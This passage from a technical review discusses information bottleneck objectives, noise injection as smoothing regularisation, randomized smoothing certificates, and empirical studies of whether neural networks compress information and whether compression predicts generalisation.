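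Kolchinsky and colleagues tested the first point on MNIST, with a layer of two units, Gaussian noise of fixed variance, and a penalty on an estimate of I(X;T). Varying β produced only three outcomes. At β = 0 there was no compression, and I(X;T) was about 11.5 bits. At small positive β the representations formed ten tight clusters, one per digit. Above β ≈ 0.45 they collapsed into a single cluster. In theory the collapse should happen at β = 1, and Kolchinsky and colleagues attribute the difference to imperfect optimisation and estimation.

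Alemi and colleagues, however, found that their networks kept different amounts of information at different values of β. The two findings are compatible because the variational loss replaces I(X;T) with an upper bound. Suppose there are two equally likely classes, with means of m and −m and noise σ. At the scale that minimizes it, the Gaussian bound is ½ log₂(1 + m²/σ²) bits. With m = 2σ, the bound is 1.2 bits, and a decoder that uses the sign of T is wrong 2.3% of the time. With m = 4σ, the bound is 2.0 bits and the error is 0.003%. Each further reduction in error raises the bound, so the best separation changes with β even though the label contains only 1 bit. In the variational version, β therefore controls how far apart the classes lie relative to the noise, rather than choosing a point on the optimal curve.

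### Squared and convex objectives

Kolchinsky and colleagues proposed squaring the input term:

I(T;Y) − βI(X;T)².

On the slope of the curve, both information terms equal the same number of bits, r, so the objective is r − βr², which is highest at r = 1/(2β). With ten equal classes, β = 0.30 selects the point at 1.66 bits, and any positive β up to 0.15 selects the corner. On MNIST, raising β now reduced the number of clusters in steps, from ten to six to three to one. The groupings confirmed the second objection. One three-cluster solution put the digit 1 in one cluster, 7 in another, and the other eight digits in the third. Other runs at the same β grouped the digits differently.

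Squaring is one choice among many. Rodríguez Gálvez, Thobaben and Skoglund (2019), in *The Convex Information Bottleneck Lagrangian*, prove that any increasing, strictly convex function of I(X;T) makes the whole sloping part of the curve reachable. If one knows the shape of the curve, as with deterministic labels, one can calculate the β that gives a desired level of compression. For unknown curves they suggest the penalty

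β exp(η(I(X;T) − r*)),

where r* is the target and η is large. At η = 200, exceeding the target by 0.1 multiplies the penalty by almost 500 million, while falling short by 0.1 makes it negligible, so training settles near r* for a wide range of β. They aimed for 2 bits on MNIST and 16 bits on TREC-6, a set of questions in six categories, and came close in both cases. The information still changed in jumps as β varied in their other experiments. The jumps matched changes in the number of clusters, though they could not explain why.

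These objectives solve the tuning problem but still allow the trivial codes, because they reward the same two quantities as the original objective. They are also unnecessary when the goal is only to keep the label and discard everything else. Kolchinsky and colleagues note that optimizing the original objective reliably produces that solution, since the solution does not depend on the exact value of β.

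Fischer's conditional entropy bottleneck (2019) changes the input term in another way, minimising I(X;T|Y) − γI(T;Y). Here I(X;T|Y) is the surplus information that also appears in the generalisation bound of Kawaguchi and colleagues. Since I(X;T|Y) = I(X;T) − I(T;Y), this is the original objective with β = 1/(1 + γ), so the argument about deterministic labels still applies. The practical difference is in the bounds, where the reference distribution is learned and depends on the label, as *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* describes. In the example with two inputs at 2 and −2, if each input is its own class, each class can have a reference that matches it exactly, and the penalty falls from 3.3 bits to zero. *Unpacking Information Bottlenecks* (2020) notes that Fischer's results compare favourably with those of Alemi and colleagues and suggests that this flexibility may be why.

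### Objectives with no gradient

Amjad and Geiger (2018), in *Learning Representations for Neural Network-Based Classification Using the Information Bottleneck Principle*, make a more basic objection, that the objective is unsuitable for training deterministic networks. Saxe and colleagues had shown that I(X;T) is infinite when the activations have a continuous distribution. Amjad and Geiger extend this result to layers wider than the input, whose activations cannot have such a distribution. Their extension holds for activation functions such as tanh and leaky ReLU and for almost every choice of weights. With a finite training set, I(X;T) changes only when two inputs with different representations come to share one, or when two that shared a representation separate. The objective is then flat almost everywhere as the weights vary, with occasional jumps, so its gradient is almost always zero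 and gradient descent cannot minimize it.

Their other objection would remain even if one could calculate and optimise the objective perfectly. A good representation should let a simple rule find the label, and small changes to the input should not alter the result. The objective rewards neither property, because reversibly scrambling a representation does not change the mutual information. In one of their examples, the input lies in one of four separate regions, which alternate between two classes. One network arranges its outputs so that a single threshold separates the classes, while another leaves the classes interleaved, yet both get the same score. In a second example, two neurons get equal scores even though one leaves a wide gap between its outputs for the two classes and the other leaves almost none, so that a little noise on the input can cause errors only in the second.

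The method of Soflaei and colleagues shows how easy it is to overlook the first objection. Their networks classify several inputs jointly, by analogy with rate distortion theory, where compressing several signals together is generally more efficient than compressing them one at a time. During training, a second network estimates the information between the inputs and the representations, and the loss penalises that estimate. They report significant gains in accuracy on images and text. But the map from inputs to representations is deterministic, so the true information is usually infinite or constant, and lowering it cannot explain the gains. Joint classification might itself improve accuracy, or the penalty might change the geometry of the representations.

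Amjad and Geiger consider several remedies. One is to apply the objective to the network's final decision instead of its activations. A decision among ten classes carries at most 3.3 bits, so the information is finite, but the penalty on I(X;T) then has little effect, and the objective still doesn't depend on the distance between classes. Another is to calculate the information as if the activations had noise, scaled to the activations so that shrinking them cannot lower the penalty. The remedy closest to the variational bottleneck is to add noise to the network itself. Representations separated by less than the noise level are then easy to confuse, so I(T;Y) falls if different classes lie close together, and scrambling a representation changes its score.

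Amjad and Geiger conclude that the variational bottleneck succeeds because it departs from the bottleneck objective in using noise, a fixed reference, and a cross-entropy loss with a simple decoder. All three favour tight, well-separated clusters. The two authors suggest that researchers might do better to design penalties that encourage such clusters directly.

Their paper is theoretical, and the experiments they cite do not test the departures separately. In the ImageNet results, a noisy layer without the information penalty (β = 0) improved accuracy over the deterministic network by only 0.12 percentage points, compared with 1.37 points with the penalty. This does not settle whether the gain came from limiting information, because training tends to remove the noise when there is no penalty. A fairer comparison would fix the noise at the level the bottleneck learned and replace the information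 penalty with an ordinary penalty on large activations.

### Information that a limited decoder can use

The lower bound in the variational loss suggests a different way to handle scrambling. The maximum of H(Y) + E[log q(y|t)] over all possible decoders q is exactly I(T;Y). If q is limited to a smaller family, such as decoders with a single layer of weights, the maximum is the label information that this family can extract, which researchers call usable information.

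In the example of the eight three-bit patterns, suppose a layer keeps the whole pattern, so that I(T;Y) = 1 bit whether the label is the first bit or the parity. A decoder that takes a weighted sum of the three bits and converts it to a probability can predict the first bit with confidence arbitrarily close to 100%, so the usable information is 1 bit. No single bit is correlated with the parity, so for that label the same kind of decoder can do no better than output 50% every time, and the usable information is zero. If the next layer computes the parity, the usable information rises to 1 bit.

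Usable information can therefore increase from one layer to the next, which the data processing inequality rules out for mutual information. This is useful for describing a classifier, whose early layers are meant to put the label in a form that the last layer can read. Usable information also meets Amjad and Geiger's demand for a simple decision rule. However, its value depends on the chosen family of decoders, much as binned information depends on the bins. For a classifier, the layers after T are a natural choice, but no choice is equally natural for comparing networks with different architectures. Limiting the decoder also leaves the other term, I(X;T), unchanged, so that term still needs noise or a substitute.

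### Recent versions

Later work has kept the variational penalty but changed what T must predict. *Deep Variational Multivariate Information Bottleneck* (2023) generalizes the derivation. One diagram specifies which variables the encoder compresses, another specifies which variables the decoder must predict, and the loss is derived from both. The loss of Alemi and colleagues is one case, in which β multiplies the label term.

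Two papers from 2025 use the same idea outside ordinary classification. *Multiview Representation Learning via Distributed Joint Latent Space Structuring* uses a coding cost of the same kind as the divergence from a reference distribution. *Rethinking Latent Redundancy in Behavior Cloning* applies an information penalty to robot control, where the target is an action rather than one of a few class labels, and demonstrators may act differently in the same situation. The argument about deterministic labels is therefore weaker there, but the cost is still an upper bound whose value depends on the reference.

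## The view that noise works by smoothing the function

Noise can also help a network by smoothing the function it learns, an explanation that doesn't require information theory. If a network has to give the right output despite random changes in a layer, the later layers must not respond too sharply to those changes. Training with noise therefore acts as a penalty on functions that change abruptly.

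This explanation is older than the bottleneck account of deep learning. In *An Equivalence between Sigmoidal Gain Scaling and Training with Noisy (Jittered) Input*, Reed, Marks and Oh (1992) point out that adding noise to the inputs changes the function the network learns. The new target is the old one convolved with the noise density, so each value becomes a weighted average of the values around it. With evenly spread inputs and Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, a target of sin(kx) becomes e^(−k²σ²/2) sin(kx). At σ = 0.1, a slow wave with k = 1 keeps 99.5% of its height, while a fast wave with k = 20 keeps only 14%.

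### The small-noise expansion

Let L(t) be the loss as a function of one layer's activations t, with the weights held fixed. Add independent Gaussian noise εᵢ with standard deviation σ to each activation. For small noise,

L(t + ε) ≈ L(t) + Σᵢ gᵢεᵢ + ½ Σᵢⱼ Hᵢⱼεᵢεⱼ,

where g holds the first derivatives of the loss and H, the Hessian, holds the second derivatives. Now average over the noise. The terms in g vanish because the noise has mean zero, and the terms with i ≠ j vanish because the noise values are independent. Each εᵢ² averages to σ², which leaves

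E[L(t + ε)] ≈ L(t) + (σ²/2) Σᵢ Hᵢᵢ.

The sum is the trace of the Hessian, so small noise penalises upward curvature of the loss. *PRISM* (2026) uses the same expansion for Gaussian noise added to a language model's embeddings, the vectors that represent its input tokens.

For a squared error ½(f(t) − y)² with a single activation, the added term is

(σ²/2) [f′(t)² + (f(t) − y) f″(t)].

The first part penalises the slope of the function. The second can be negative where the function peaks above the label, because noise there lowers the output on average and brings it closer to the label.

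Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, shows that the second part drops out for noise on the inputs. A sufficiently flexible network that minimises the total error gives outputs within order σ² of the average label for each input, so the second part, averaged over the labels, contributes only at order σ⁴. The remaining penalty is σ²/2 times the sum of the squared slopes. This is a form of Tikhonov regularisation, the standard name for penalties on a function's derivatives. With a cross-entropy loss, the penalty divides each squared slope by f(1 − f), where f is the predicted probability. One could therefore train with the penalty instead of adding noise.

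Bishop's argument assumes a large dataset. According to *Physiological Noise Augmentation Improves Non-Invasive Brain-to-Speech* (2026), the effect of noise also reduces to a slope penalty if the model is locally linear in the directions of the noise, or if the gradient of the loss is close to zero. Because of the second condition, the approximation improves as training converges. *Shortcut Invariance* (2025) notes that in ReLU classifiers the curvature of the outputs is zero almost everywhere. But at the kink of a ReLU, noise raises the average activation from 0 to about 0.4σ, and an expansion in σ² misses this effect because it is proportional to σ.

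### One example, three functions

Suppose a network must output 0 when an activation is 0, and compare three functions of the form f(t) = sin(kt). All of them fit this example perfectly without noise. With σ = 0.1, the average squared error, halved as before, is:

| k (slope at t = 0) | Small-noise penalty, ½σ²k² | Exact average loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| 5 | 0.125 | 0.098 |
| 20 | 2.0 | 0.25 |

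Adding noise favours the function with the gentlest slope, although nothing in the example distinguishes between them. The approximation is good at k = 1 but eight times too high at k = 20, where one standard deviation of noise covers about a third of a wavelength. "Small" noise therefore means noise that is small relative to the distance over which the function bends.

### Dropout as a weight penalty

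Wager, Wang and Liang (2013), in *Dropout Training as Adaptive Regularization*, apply the expansion to dropout in models with a single layer of weights. Such a model computes z = Σⱼ wⱼxⱼ from features xⱼ. Dropout sets each feature to zero with probability ρ and divides the survivors by 1 − ρ, so the average of z stays the same. Its variance is

ρ/(1 − ρ) × Σⱼ xⱼ²wⱼ².

In logistic regression, a sigmoid turns z into a probability p for one of two classes, and the second derivative of the loss with respect to z is p(1 − p). For each training example, dropout therefore adds approximately

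½ × ρ/(1 − ρ) × p(1 − p) × Σⱼ xⱼ²wⱼ².

An ordinary L2 penalty depends only on the size of the weight. The dropout penalty also depends on the data. It is zero when the feature is absent, and it shrinks as the prediction becomes more certain. With ρ = ½, a weight of 2 on a feature with value 1 gives a penalty of 0.5 at p = 0.5 but only 0.02 at p = 0.99.

Dropout should therefore suit features that are rare but decisive, such as a telling word in a document. Wager and colleagues tested this in a simulation with 50 useful features, each active 4% of the time, and 1,000 useless ones that were always active. On test examples with an active useful feature, dropout reached 73% accuracy and the L2 penalty 66%. Over all test examples, dropout reached 55% and the L2 penalty 53%. They designed the simulation to favour dropout, so it confirms the mechanism but not how much it matters in practice.

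In linear regression, the factor p(1 − p) becomes 1, and dropout is equivalent to an L2 penalty after rescaling each feature. Additive noise in linear regression is exactly equivalent to an ordinary L2 penalty.

The same distinction applies to noise in a hidden layer. If the output is linear in the activations tᵢ, with weights wᵢ, and neuron i has noise of variance σ²tᵢ^α, the noise adds ½σ² Σᵢ wᵢ²tᵢ^α to the halved squared error. Additive noise has α = 0, Poisson noise α = 1 and multiplicative noise α = 2. According to *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (2025), certain kinds of activity-dependent noise lead networks to form separate modules, while additive Gaussian noise does not. The effect of noise therefore depends on how it scales with the activations as well as on how much there is.

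In deep networks, the averaged penalty accounts for only part of what dropout does. In *The Implicit and Explicit Regularization Effects of Dropout*, Wei, Kakade and Ma (2020) experimentally separate an explicit effect, which is the change in the average loss, from an implicit one, which comes from the randomness of each training step, much like the randomness of small batches. They derive a penalty for each effect and report that the two penalties can replace dropout in practice.

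### Gaussian noise in every layer

Camuto, Willetts and colleagues (2020), in *Explicit Regularisation in Gaussian Noise Injections*, extend the analysis to additive noise in the input and every hidden layer. The main part of the resulting penalty is

R = ½ Σ_ℓ σ_ℓ² Tr(J_ℓᵀ H J_ℓ),

averaged over the training examples. J_ℓ, the Jacobian, holds the slopes of the network's outputs with respect to the activations of layer ℓ. H now holds the second derivatives of the loss with respect to the outputs. For squared error H is the identity matrix, so R is just the sum of all squared slopes, weighted by the noise variances. For cross-entropy, H depends on the predicted probabilities but not on the label, and it shrinks as predictions become confident.

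Camuto and colleagues then express the penalty in terms of frequencies. The squared slope of sin(kt) grows with k², so the penalty falls most heavily on fast oscillations. The penalty also builds up with depth. The map from layer ℓ − 1 to layer ℓ affects how the output responds to noise in the input and in every hidden layer before ℓ, so its slope enters R in ℓ terms. Camuto and colleagues therefore expected later layers to learn smoother functions. In six-layer ReLU networks trained to fit a sum of ten sine waves, noise favoured low frequencies, and the size of the active weights fell from layer to layer. Without noise, the weights did not show this ordering.

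Camuto and colleagues' most informative test replaced the noise with R. On SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers, networks trained with R and no noise had a test loss similar to that of networks trained with noise. The evidence that R outweighs the terms left out of the expansion is weaker. R was larger than those terms at initialisation and over the first 100 training steps, but this is weak evidence about the end of training. Their theorem also requires smooth functions, so it does not cover ReLU.

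### A guarantee from averaging

A slope penalty makes a function smoother near the training examples on average, but it does not limit how steep the function can be elsewhere. Averaging at inference does give such a limit. In randomised smoothing, one adds Gaussian noise to an input many times, runs the classifier on each noisy copy, and returns the most common answer. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, prove that if the classifier gives one class with probability p > ½ under this noise, no change to the input shorter than

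σΦ⁻¹(p)

alters the most common answer. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, and length is the ordinary Euclidean distance. The other classes may share the remaining probability in any way. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, the radius is 0.5 × 2.33 = 1.16. On images with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, a change of length 1 could alter one pixel by its full range or 100 pixels by a tenth of it.

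The proof looks for the worst possible classifier. Changing the input by δ shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ. Of all classifiers that give the class with probability p before the shift, the one that loses most has a flat boundary at right angles to δ. After the shift, its probability for that class is

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − |δ|/σ).

In the example, a shift of length 1 lowers the probability from 99% to 63%, and a shift of 1.16 lowers it to 50%. For any other classifier that starts at 99%, the same shifts leave the probability at least this high. Since the flat boundary attains the limit, no larger radius follows from p alone.

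The theorem holds for any classifier, even one that is arbitrarily jagged or contains noise of its own. Cohen and colleagues cite a later result that explains this by showing that the averaged probability, once converted by Φ⁻¹, cannot change by more than 1/σ per unit of distance. The noise smooths the function directly, without training. But the classifier must still recognise noisy images, so Cohen and colleagues also trained theirs with noise.

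The guarantee has several drawbacks. Nobody can calculate p exactly for a large network, so Cohen and colleagues estimated it from 100,000 noisy copies of each image, which took 110 seconds per image on ImageNet. They allowed a 0.1% chance of a false certificate. With that many samples, the certified radius can be at most about 3.8σ, even if the network gives every copy the same label. More noise allows larger radii but removes detail from the image. At σ = 0.25, the averaged classifier was right on 67% of ImageNet images, and on 49% it was right with a certified radius of at least 0.5. At σ = 1, it was right on only 44%, and on 12% it was right with a certified radius of at least 3. Wrong answers can also be certified, because the certificate guarantees only that the answer stays the same within the radius.

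*Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) describes an alternative that needs one pass and no sampling. Every layer has a known Lipschitz constant by design, which is an upper limit on how much the layer can enlarge the distance between two inputs. The gap between the two highest class scores then gives a certified radius. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) combines the two approaches by using a local Lipschitz constant to refine the radius from smoothing.

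### Carrying the guarantee to an inner layer

Noise in a hidden layer gives the same certificate for changes to that layer's activations. But an adversary usually changes the input, and the layers before the noise can turn a small change in the input into a large change in the activations. Zeng, Su and Huang (2021) show in *Certified Defense via Latent Space Randomized Smoothing with Orthogonal Encoders* that the radius in the input is at least R/L, where R is the radius in the activations and L is the Lipschitz constant of the layers before the noise. If R = 1.16 and L = 10, the certified radius in the input is 0.116.

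Enlarging the activations lets a network escape fixed noise in the rescaling example, but it does not help here. It can raise R by making the noise relatively smaller, but it also raises L. Zeng and colleagues used early layers that preserve distances, so L = 1. Because only the later layers process every noisy copy, certifying a CIFAR-10 image took about 8 seconds instead of 12, with some loss of performance.

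A useful L is hard to find for an ordinary network. Multiplying the constants of the individual layers gives a valid limit, but usually one that is much too high. For example, ten layers that can each double a distance give L = 1,024. Standard attention layers, the core of transformer language models, have no finite constant over all possible inputs. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

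*Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy* (2018) proposed an earlier certificate for networks with an internal noise layer. That certificate also requires that no connection bypass the noise layer and that predictions average over repeated draws of the noise. A network that had noise only during training may well be smoother, but it has no such certificate.

### Where smoothing and compression part

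The two views look at opposite sides of the noise. Suppose a neuron computes T = f(X) + Z, where f is smooth and one-to-one and Z is Gaussian noise with a small σ. Then

I(X;T) ≈ h(X) + E[log₂ |f′(X)|] − ½ log₂(2πeσ²),

where h is differential entropy. The information depends on the slope of f, the part of the network *before* the noise. The smoothing penalty depends on the slope *after* it. Doubling the activations and halving the outgoing weights adds one bit of information while cutting the slope penalty to a quarter. If nothing limits the size of the activations, the smoothing view therefore predicts that training with additive noise will raise I(X;T). Compression requires a further constraint, such as a bounded activation function, a penalty on weights, or the penalty on large activations in the variational loss.

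With such a constraint, both views predict that training will move different classes several σ apart, so that noise rarely causes confusion between them. They differ about inputs of the same class. The bottleneck objective rewards a layer for erasing the differences between those inputs, whereas the slope penalty gives it no reason to do so if the later layers already ignore them.

A representation can also be compressed without being smooth. As the weight of the single tanh neuron rises from 1 to 100, its binned information falls, but its slope at zero grows a hundredfold, so tiny changes near zero can flip its output. Conversely, the distance-preserving layers of Zeng and colleagues never map two inputs to the same output, yet they pass on the full certified radius.

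R works as a substitute for noise, which favours the smoothing view of additive noise. A network trained with R is deterministic, so a fall in I(X;T) is unlikely to explain why it performs like a network trained with noise. But Camuto and colleagues did not measure whether the R-trained network's representations cluster, so clustering might still contribute to the benefit.

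## Do networks compress, and do those that compress generalise better?

In 2020, Geiger reviewed 20 information-plane studies. Six found compression, five found none and nine had mixed results. He judged the evidence for a causal link between compression and generalisation less convincing than the evidence against one. The studies used different estimators as well as different networks, so some of the disagreement may come from how they measured information. A better test uses networks whose information researchers can calculate exactly, or estimate with a known error.

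### A formula for wide networks

Binning fails in wide layers, so Gabrié, Manoel and colleagues (2018), in *Entropy and mutual information in models of deep neural networks*, derived a formula for a layer's entropy that doesn't require samples. They used the replica method, a heuristic from statistical physics for averaging over large random systems. For layer ℓ, the formula replaces an integral over hundreds or thousands of dimensions with an optimisation over 4ℓ numbers.

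The formula should be exact for very wide layers whose weight matrices are independent of one another and have no preferred directions. Any weight matrix factors as W = USV, where V rotates the input, S stretches or shrinks it along each axis, and U rotates the result. Random initial weights meet the condition, but ordinary training can break it. Gabrié and colleagues therefore fixed U and V at random rotations and trained only S, so a layer with n inputs and n outputs has n trainable numbers instead of n². The constraint reduces accuracy somewhat. On MNIST, a network with one ReLU layer reached 98.2% when they trained all its weights, 96.4% when three constrained layers replaced the first weight matrix, and 94.6% when that matrix stayed random.

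They proved the formula for two nonlinear layers with Gaussian random weights. For trained networks they checked it only in the linear case, where exact values are available for comparison.

They first took an untrained random network with two layers of 1,000 neurons and scaled its weights up from small to large. With hard tanh, which is a straight line between −1 and 1 and flat outside that range, the information about the input rose and then fell as the neurons saturated, while with ReLU it only rose. The single tanh neuron had shown the same rise and fall under binning, but the formula used here needs no bins, so binning is not required to produce the effect. They also tested the kernel density and nearest-neighbour estimators that Saxe and colleagues had used. Both followed the direction of the change, but they overestimated the entropy of the hard-tanh network, and in the ReLU network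 their estimates grew about twice as fast as the formula's.

For their main experiment, Gabrié and colleagues chose a task in which most of the input information was irrelevant. They drew 100 random numbers, turned them into 500 correlated inputs, and trained two networks to recover the sign of the first number. One network alternated linear and ReLU layers and reached 99.1% accuracy on test data. The other used hard tanh in place of ReLU and reached 99.6%. I(X;T) fell during training in every hidden layer of both networks, although in some layers it rose early on.

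ReLU networks can therefore compress by a measure that has no sampling error. But the measure assumes noise, and the networks ran without any. The calculation added Gaussian noise with a variance of 0.00001 just before the activation function, a choice that Gabrié and colleagues call "somewhat arbitrary". The first hidden layer was linear and had fixed rotations, so its information could fall only if some of its stretching factors shrank relative to this noise. Later layers can compensate for smaller activations, as in the rescaling example, so part of the measured compression may be a change of scale.

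Gabrié and colleagues found no clear link between compression and generalisation. In the hard-tanh network, two layers did not compress at first, yet test accuracy did not lag behind training accuracy. They also trained three hard-tanh networks that differed only in the size of their initial weights. I(X;T) fell throughout training in one network, rose throughout in another, and both rose and fell in the third. The two networks with larger initial weights both ended at 99.4% test accuracy, even though I(X;T) changed differently in each, and the one with the smallest ended at 97.4%. A second run with a different random seed showed the same pattern.

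### Networks that round their activations

Lorenzen and colleagues did not need to assume noise, because their networks round their own activations. After each layer, the network rounds every activation to one of 2^k evenly spaced values (256 when k = 8) between the layer's lowest and highest activations in that epoch, then passes on the rounded value. Only the gradient calculation uses unrounded values.

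They trained tanh and ReLU versions of the original network on the 12-input problem, 50 times each, and calculated the information over all 4,096 patterns. The last tanh hidden layer fitted, compressed briefly, fitted again and then compressed. The earlier tanh layers stayed almost constant near the maximum of 12 bits. In the ReLU network, I(X;T) was below 12 bits in every hidden layer but did not fall, and in the last hidden layer it rose slightly after about 1,800 epochs. The output layer compressed in both networks.

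The amount of compression observed depends on the precision. With 4 bits per activation, several more tanh layers separated in the information plane, and the paths resembled the original binned plots. With 32 bits, almost no information was lost from layer to layer. This resembles the dependence on bin width, except that the precision is now a property of the network, so its effect on performance can be tested. Lorenzen and colleagues report that the 4-bit networks fitted the data less well and infer that coarse binning ignores information the network needs. However, they describe the loss of accuracy as slight in their appendix, which weakens this inference.

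They also trained the 8-bit networks on randomly shuffled labels for 1,000 epochs before switching to the correct ones. During the random-label stage, I(X;T) rose, and so did I(T;Y), the hidden layers' information about the *true* labels, which the networks had not yet seen. Accuracy did not improve. A layer that separates more of its inputs also separates more inputs of different classes, whether or not later layers can use the difference, so a rise in I(T;Y) does not prove that a network is learning the task.

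On MNIST, Lorenzen and colleagues trained a ReLU network with hidden layers of 16, 8, 4 and 2 neurons. Its ReLU layers compressed slightly at around epoch 1,500, and it reached about 90% accuracy. Networks without a layer as narrow as two neurons reached about 95% or more, although their hidden layers stayed at or near the maximum information throughout training. Lorenzen and colleagues concluded that these networks lose very little information and that the information plane is of limited use for studying them.

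### How many examples an estimate needs

Nothnagel and Geiger (2026) argue in *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks* that such flat lines can also appear because the dataset is too small to show a change. In a deterministic network with discrete activations, I(X;T) equals the entropy of T. The simplest way to estimate it is to run N inputs through the network, count how often each activation pattern occurs, and put these frequencies into the entropy formula. If every input produces a different pattern, each frequency is 1/N and the estimate is log₂ N, whatever the true value. With 10,000 inputs the estimate cannot exceed 13.3 bits, so a layer whose information fell from 30 bits to 20 would appear unchanged.

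A layer of d binary neurons has k = 2^d possible patterns. From a theorem on entropy estimation, Nothnagel and Geiger take the number of inputs required to be of order k²/(log k)². They conclude that about 800 inputs support layers of up to 7 binary neurons and that 10,000 support 10. With a constant of 1 and logarithms to base 2, the formula gives roughly these figures:

| Layer | Possible patterns | Inputs required |
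|---|---|---|
| 7 binary neurons | 128 | 330 |
| 8 binary neurons | 256 | 1,000 |
| 10 binary neurons | 1,024 | 10,500 |
| 2 neurons with 8 bits each | 65,536 | 17 million |
| 20 binary neurons | 1 million | 2.7 billion |
| 8 neurons with 8 bits each | 2 × 10¹⁹ | 10³⁵ |

They tested the rule on random binary vectors of known entropy. With 1,000 samples, the estimate began to fall short at 7 or 8 dimensions and levelled off near 10 bits, whereas the true entropy of 20 fair coin flips is 20 bits.

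The rule is conservative, because the theorem marks where better estimators start to beat simple counting, and counting can still be useful beyond that point. When all k patterns are in use and N is large, counting underestimates the entropy by about (k − 1)/(2N) nats. The error is 0.11 bits for 7 neurons and 800 inputs, and 0.07 bits for 10 neurons and 10,000 inputs, so somewhat wider layers would still give usable values. A layer that uses only a few of its possible patterns also needs fewer inputs. Nothnagel and Geiger reply that nobody knows in advance whether a layer will do this, and that estimates near log₂ N early in training are a sign that the ceiling has been reached.

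They apply this criticism to the 8-bit networks of Lorenzen and colleagues without distinguishing between the two tasks. But in the 12-input problem, the 4,096 patterns are the entire population of inputs, all equally likely. Lorenzen and colleagues used every pattern, so their values have no sampling error, however wide the layer, and the contrast between tanh and ReLU on that problem still holds.

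The objection applies to MNIST, whose 70,000 images are a sample from an unlimited number of possible handwritten digits. Even the two-neuron layer is far outside the rule. Its slight compression shows that more of these images came to share the same rounded activations, but the size of the change for handwritten digits in general is unknown. Likewise, the flat lines of the wider networks show that those networks kept nearly all the images in the dataset distinct, but not that they would keep all possible digits distinct. Lorenzen and colleagues had explicitly set this uncertainty aside.

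### 375 binary networks

Nothnagel and Geiger then trained networks that mostly follow the rule. Each neuron in the fully connected hidden layers outputs 1 if its sum is positive and 0 otherwise, while the weights keep full precision. The gradient of this step is zero almost everywhere, so training treats the step as a straight line for sums between −1 and 1 and sets the gradient to zero outside that range.

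They ran each of 125 experiments three times, training every network for 3,000 epochs. They used the 12-input problem, MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothing in ten classes) and CIFAR-10. The architectures ranged from four small layers to LeNet-5, an early convolutional network whose convolutional layers they left unrounded. Many of the experiments varied the weight decay. The measured layers usually had 10 neurons, and all estimates came from validation or test data.

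Their compression score is the drop from the highest estimate of I(X;T) during training to the average over the last 50 epochs, divided by that highest estimate. A layer whose estimate falls from a peak of 8 bits to an average of 6 scores 25%. In the weight-decay experiments, every group showed some compression, and a large majority of experiments scored 25% or more. Stronger weight decay tended to increase the score, more clearly on the 12-input problem and CIFAR-10 than on the other two datasets.

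So these networks do compress, but three examples show how much one score can hide:

- On MNIST, a network with 96.8% accuracy compressed strongly within the first hundred epochs. Its last hidden layer ended just above log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits, which suggests that it had settled on about ten binary patterns, one for each digit.
- On Fashion-MNIST, the last hidden layer of a network with 83.0% accuracy compressed at first, but its information then rose towards that of the layer before. If the two values became equal, the last layer would only be relabelling the patterns it received, and so would be redundant.
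- On CIFAR-10, a LeNet-5 with 53.3% accuracy lost information about the input early and faster than it gained information about the label.

In all three examples, I(X;T) was highest at the first epoch, so the early rise in the original plots was missing. Nothnagel and Geiger suggest that this is because a binary neuron turns even a tiny positive sum into a 1, so small random weights produce many different patterns from the start instead of filling only a few central bins. This supports Saxe and colleagues' view that the early rise in binned information can come from growing weights.

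A binary neuron is in effect always saturated, so the study extends the findings for tanh to larger datasets but provides little evidence about hidden layers of ReLU neurons. The quantised networks on the 12-input problem show that ReLU layers need not compress, while the constrained networks of Gabrié and colleagues show that they can, given the noise those researchers chose.

To test the link with generalisation, Nothnagel and Geiger compared I(X;T) with validation accuracy, both averaged over the last 50 epochs. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two quantities put the networks in the same order and −1 if they put them in opposite orders. A negative value means that networks with less information about the input were more accurate, as the compression theory predicts. These are the results for the last hidden layer in the groups where weight decay varied:

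| Dataset | Hidden layers | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 12-input problem | 10–8–6–4 | +0.55 |
| MNIST | 1024–20–20–20–10 | −0.76 |
| MNIST | LeNet-5 | −0.57 |
| MNIST | 50–10–10 | +0.38 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 1024–20–20–20–10 | −0.36 |
| Fashion-MNIST | LeNet-5 | −0.29 (not significant) |
| Fashion-MNIST | 50–10–10 | +0.77 |
| CIFAR-10 | LeNet-5 | −0.64 |
| CIFAR-10 | Small LeNet-5 | −0.26 (not significant) |

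The paper gives 19 correlations across all layers and groups. Twelve are significantly positive, four are significantly negative, and three are not significant. Two of the positive correlations come from layers of 8 and 10 neurons on the 12-input problem, and these layers are too wide for the about 800 validation patterns.

The highest correlation, +0.86, comes from networks on Fashion-MNIST that pass the data through a narrow layer before the last one. Judging by the number of experiments, this group varied the width of the narrow layer, from 2 to 10 neurons, rather than the weight decay. Two binary neurons can pass on only four patterns, so the last layer can carry at most 2 bits, and the network can be right on at most 40% of images from ten equally common classes. The narrow layer therefore causes both the low information and the low accuracy. The conclusion that the link depends on the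 task and architecture holds without the groups that varied the width, because the remaining correlations still range from −0.76 to +0.77.

### Compression by failing to learn

As in the example of the eight three-bit patterns, a layer can also compress its input by discarding information needed for the task. Suppose one network keeps 3.3 bits about which of ten classes an image belongs to and 1.7 bits of irrelevant detail, while another keeps 2 bits about the class and 1 bit of detail. The second network compresses more, keeping 3 bits in total rather than 5, but it cannot tell all ten classes apart.

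This is underfitting, and strong weight decay can cause it. In the 50–10–10 network on Fashion-MNIST, moderate weight decay raised both accuracy and I(X;T), but beyond a certain strength both fell, so the two were strongly positively correlated. The correlation could also be negative where a penalty removes mostly irrelevant detail, so its sign depends partly on which strengths of weight decay the experimenters try.

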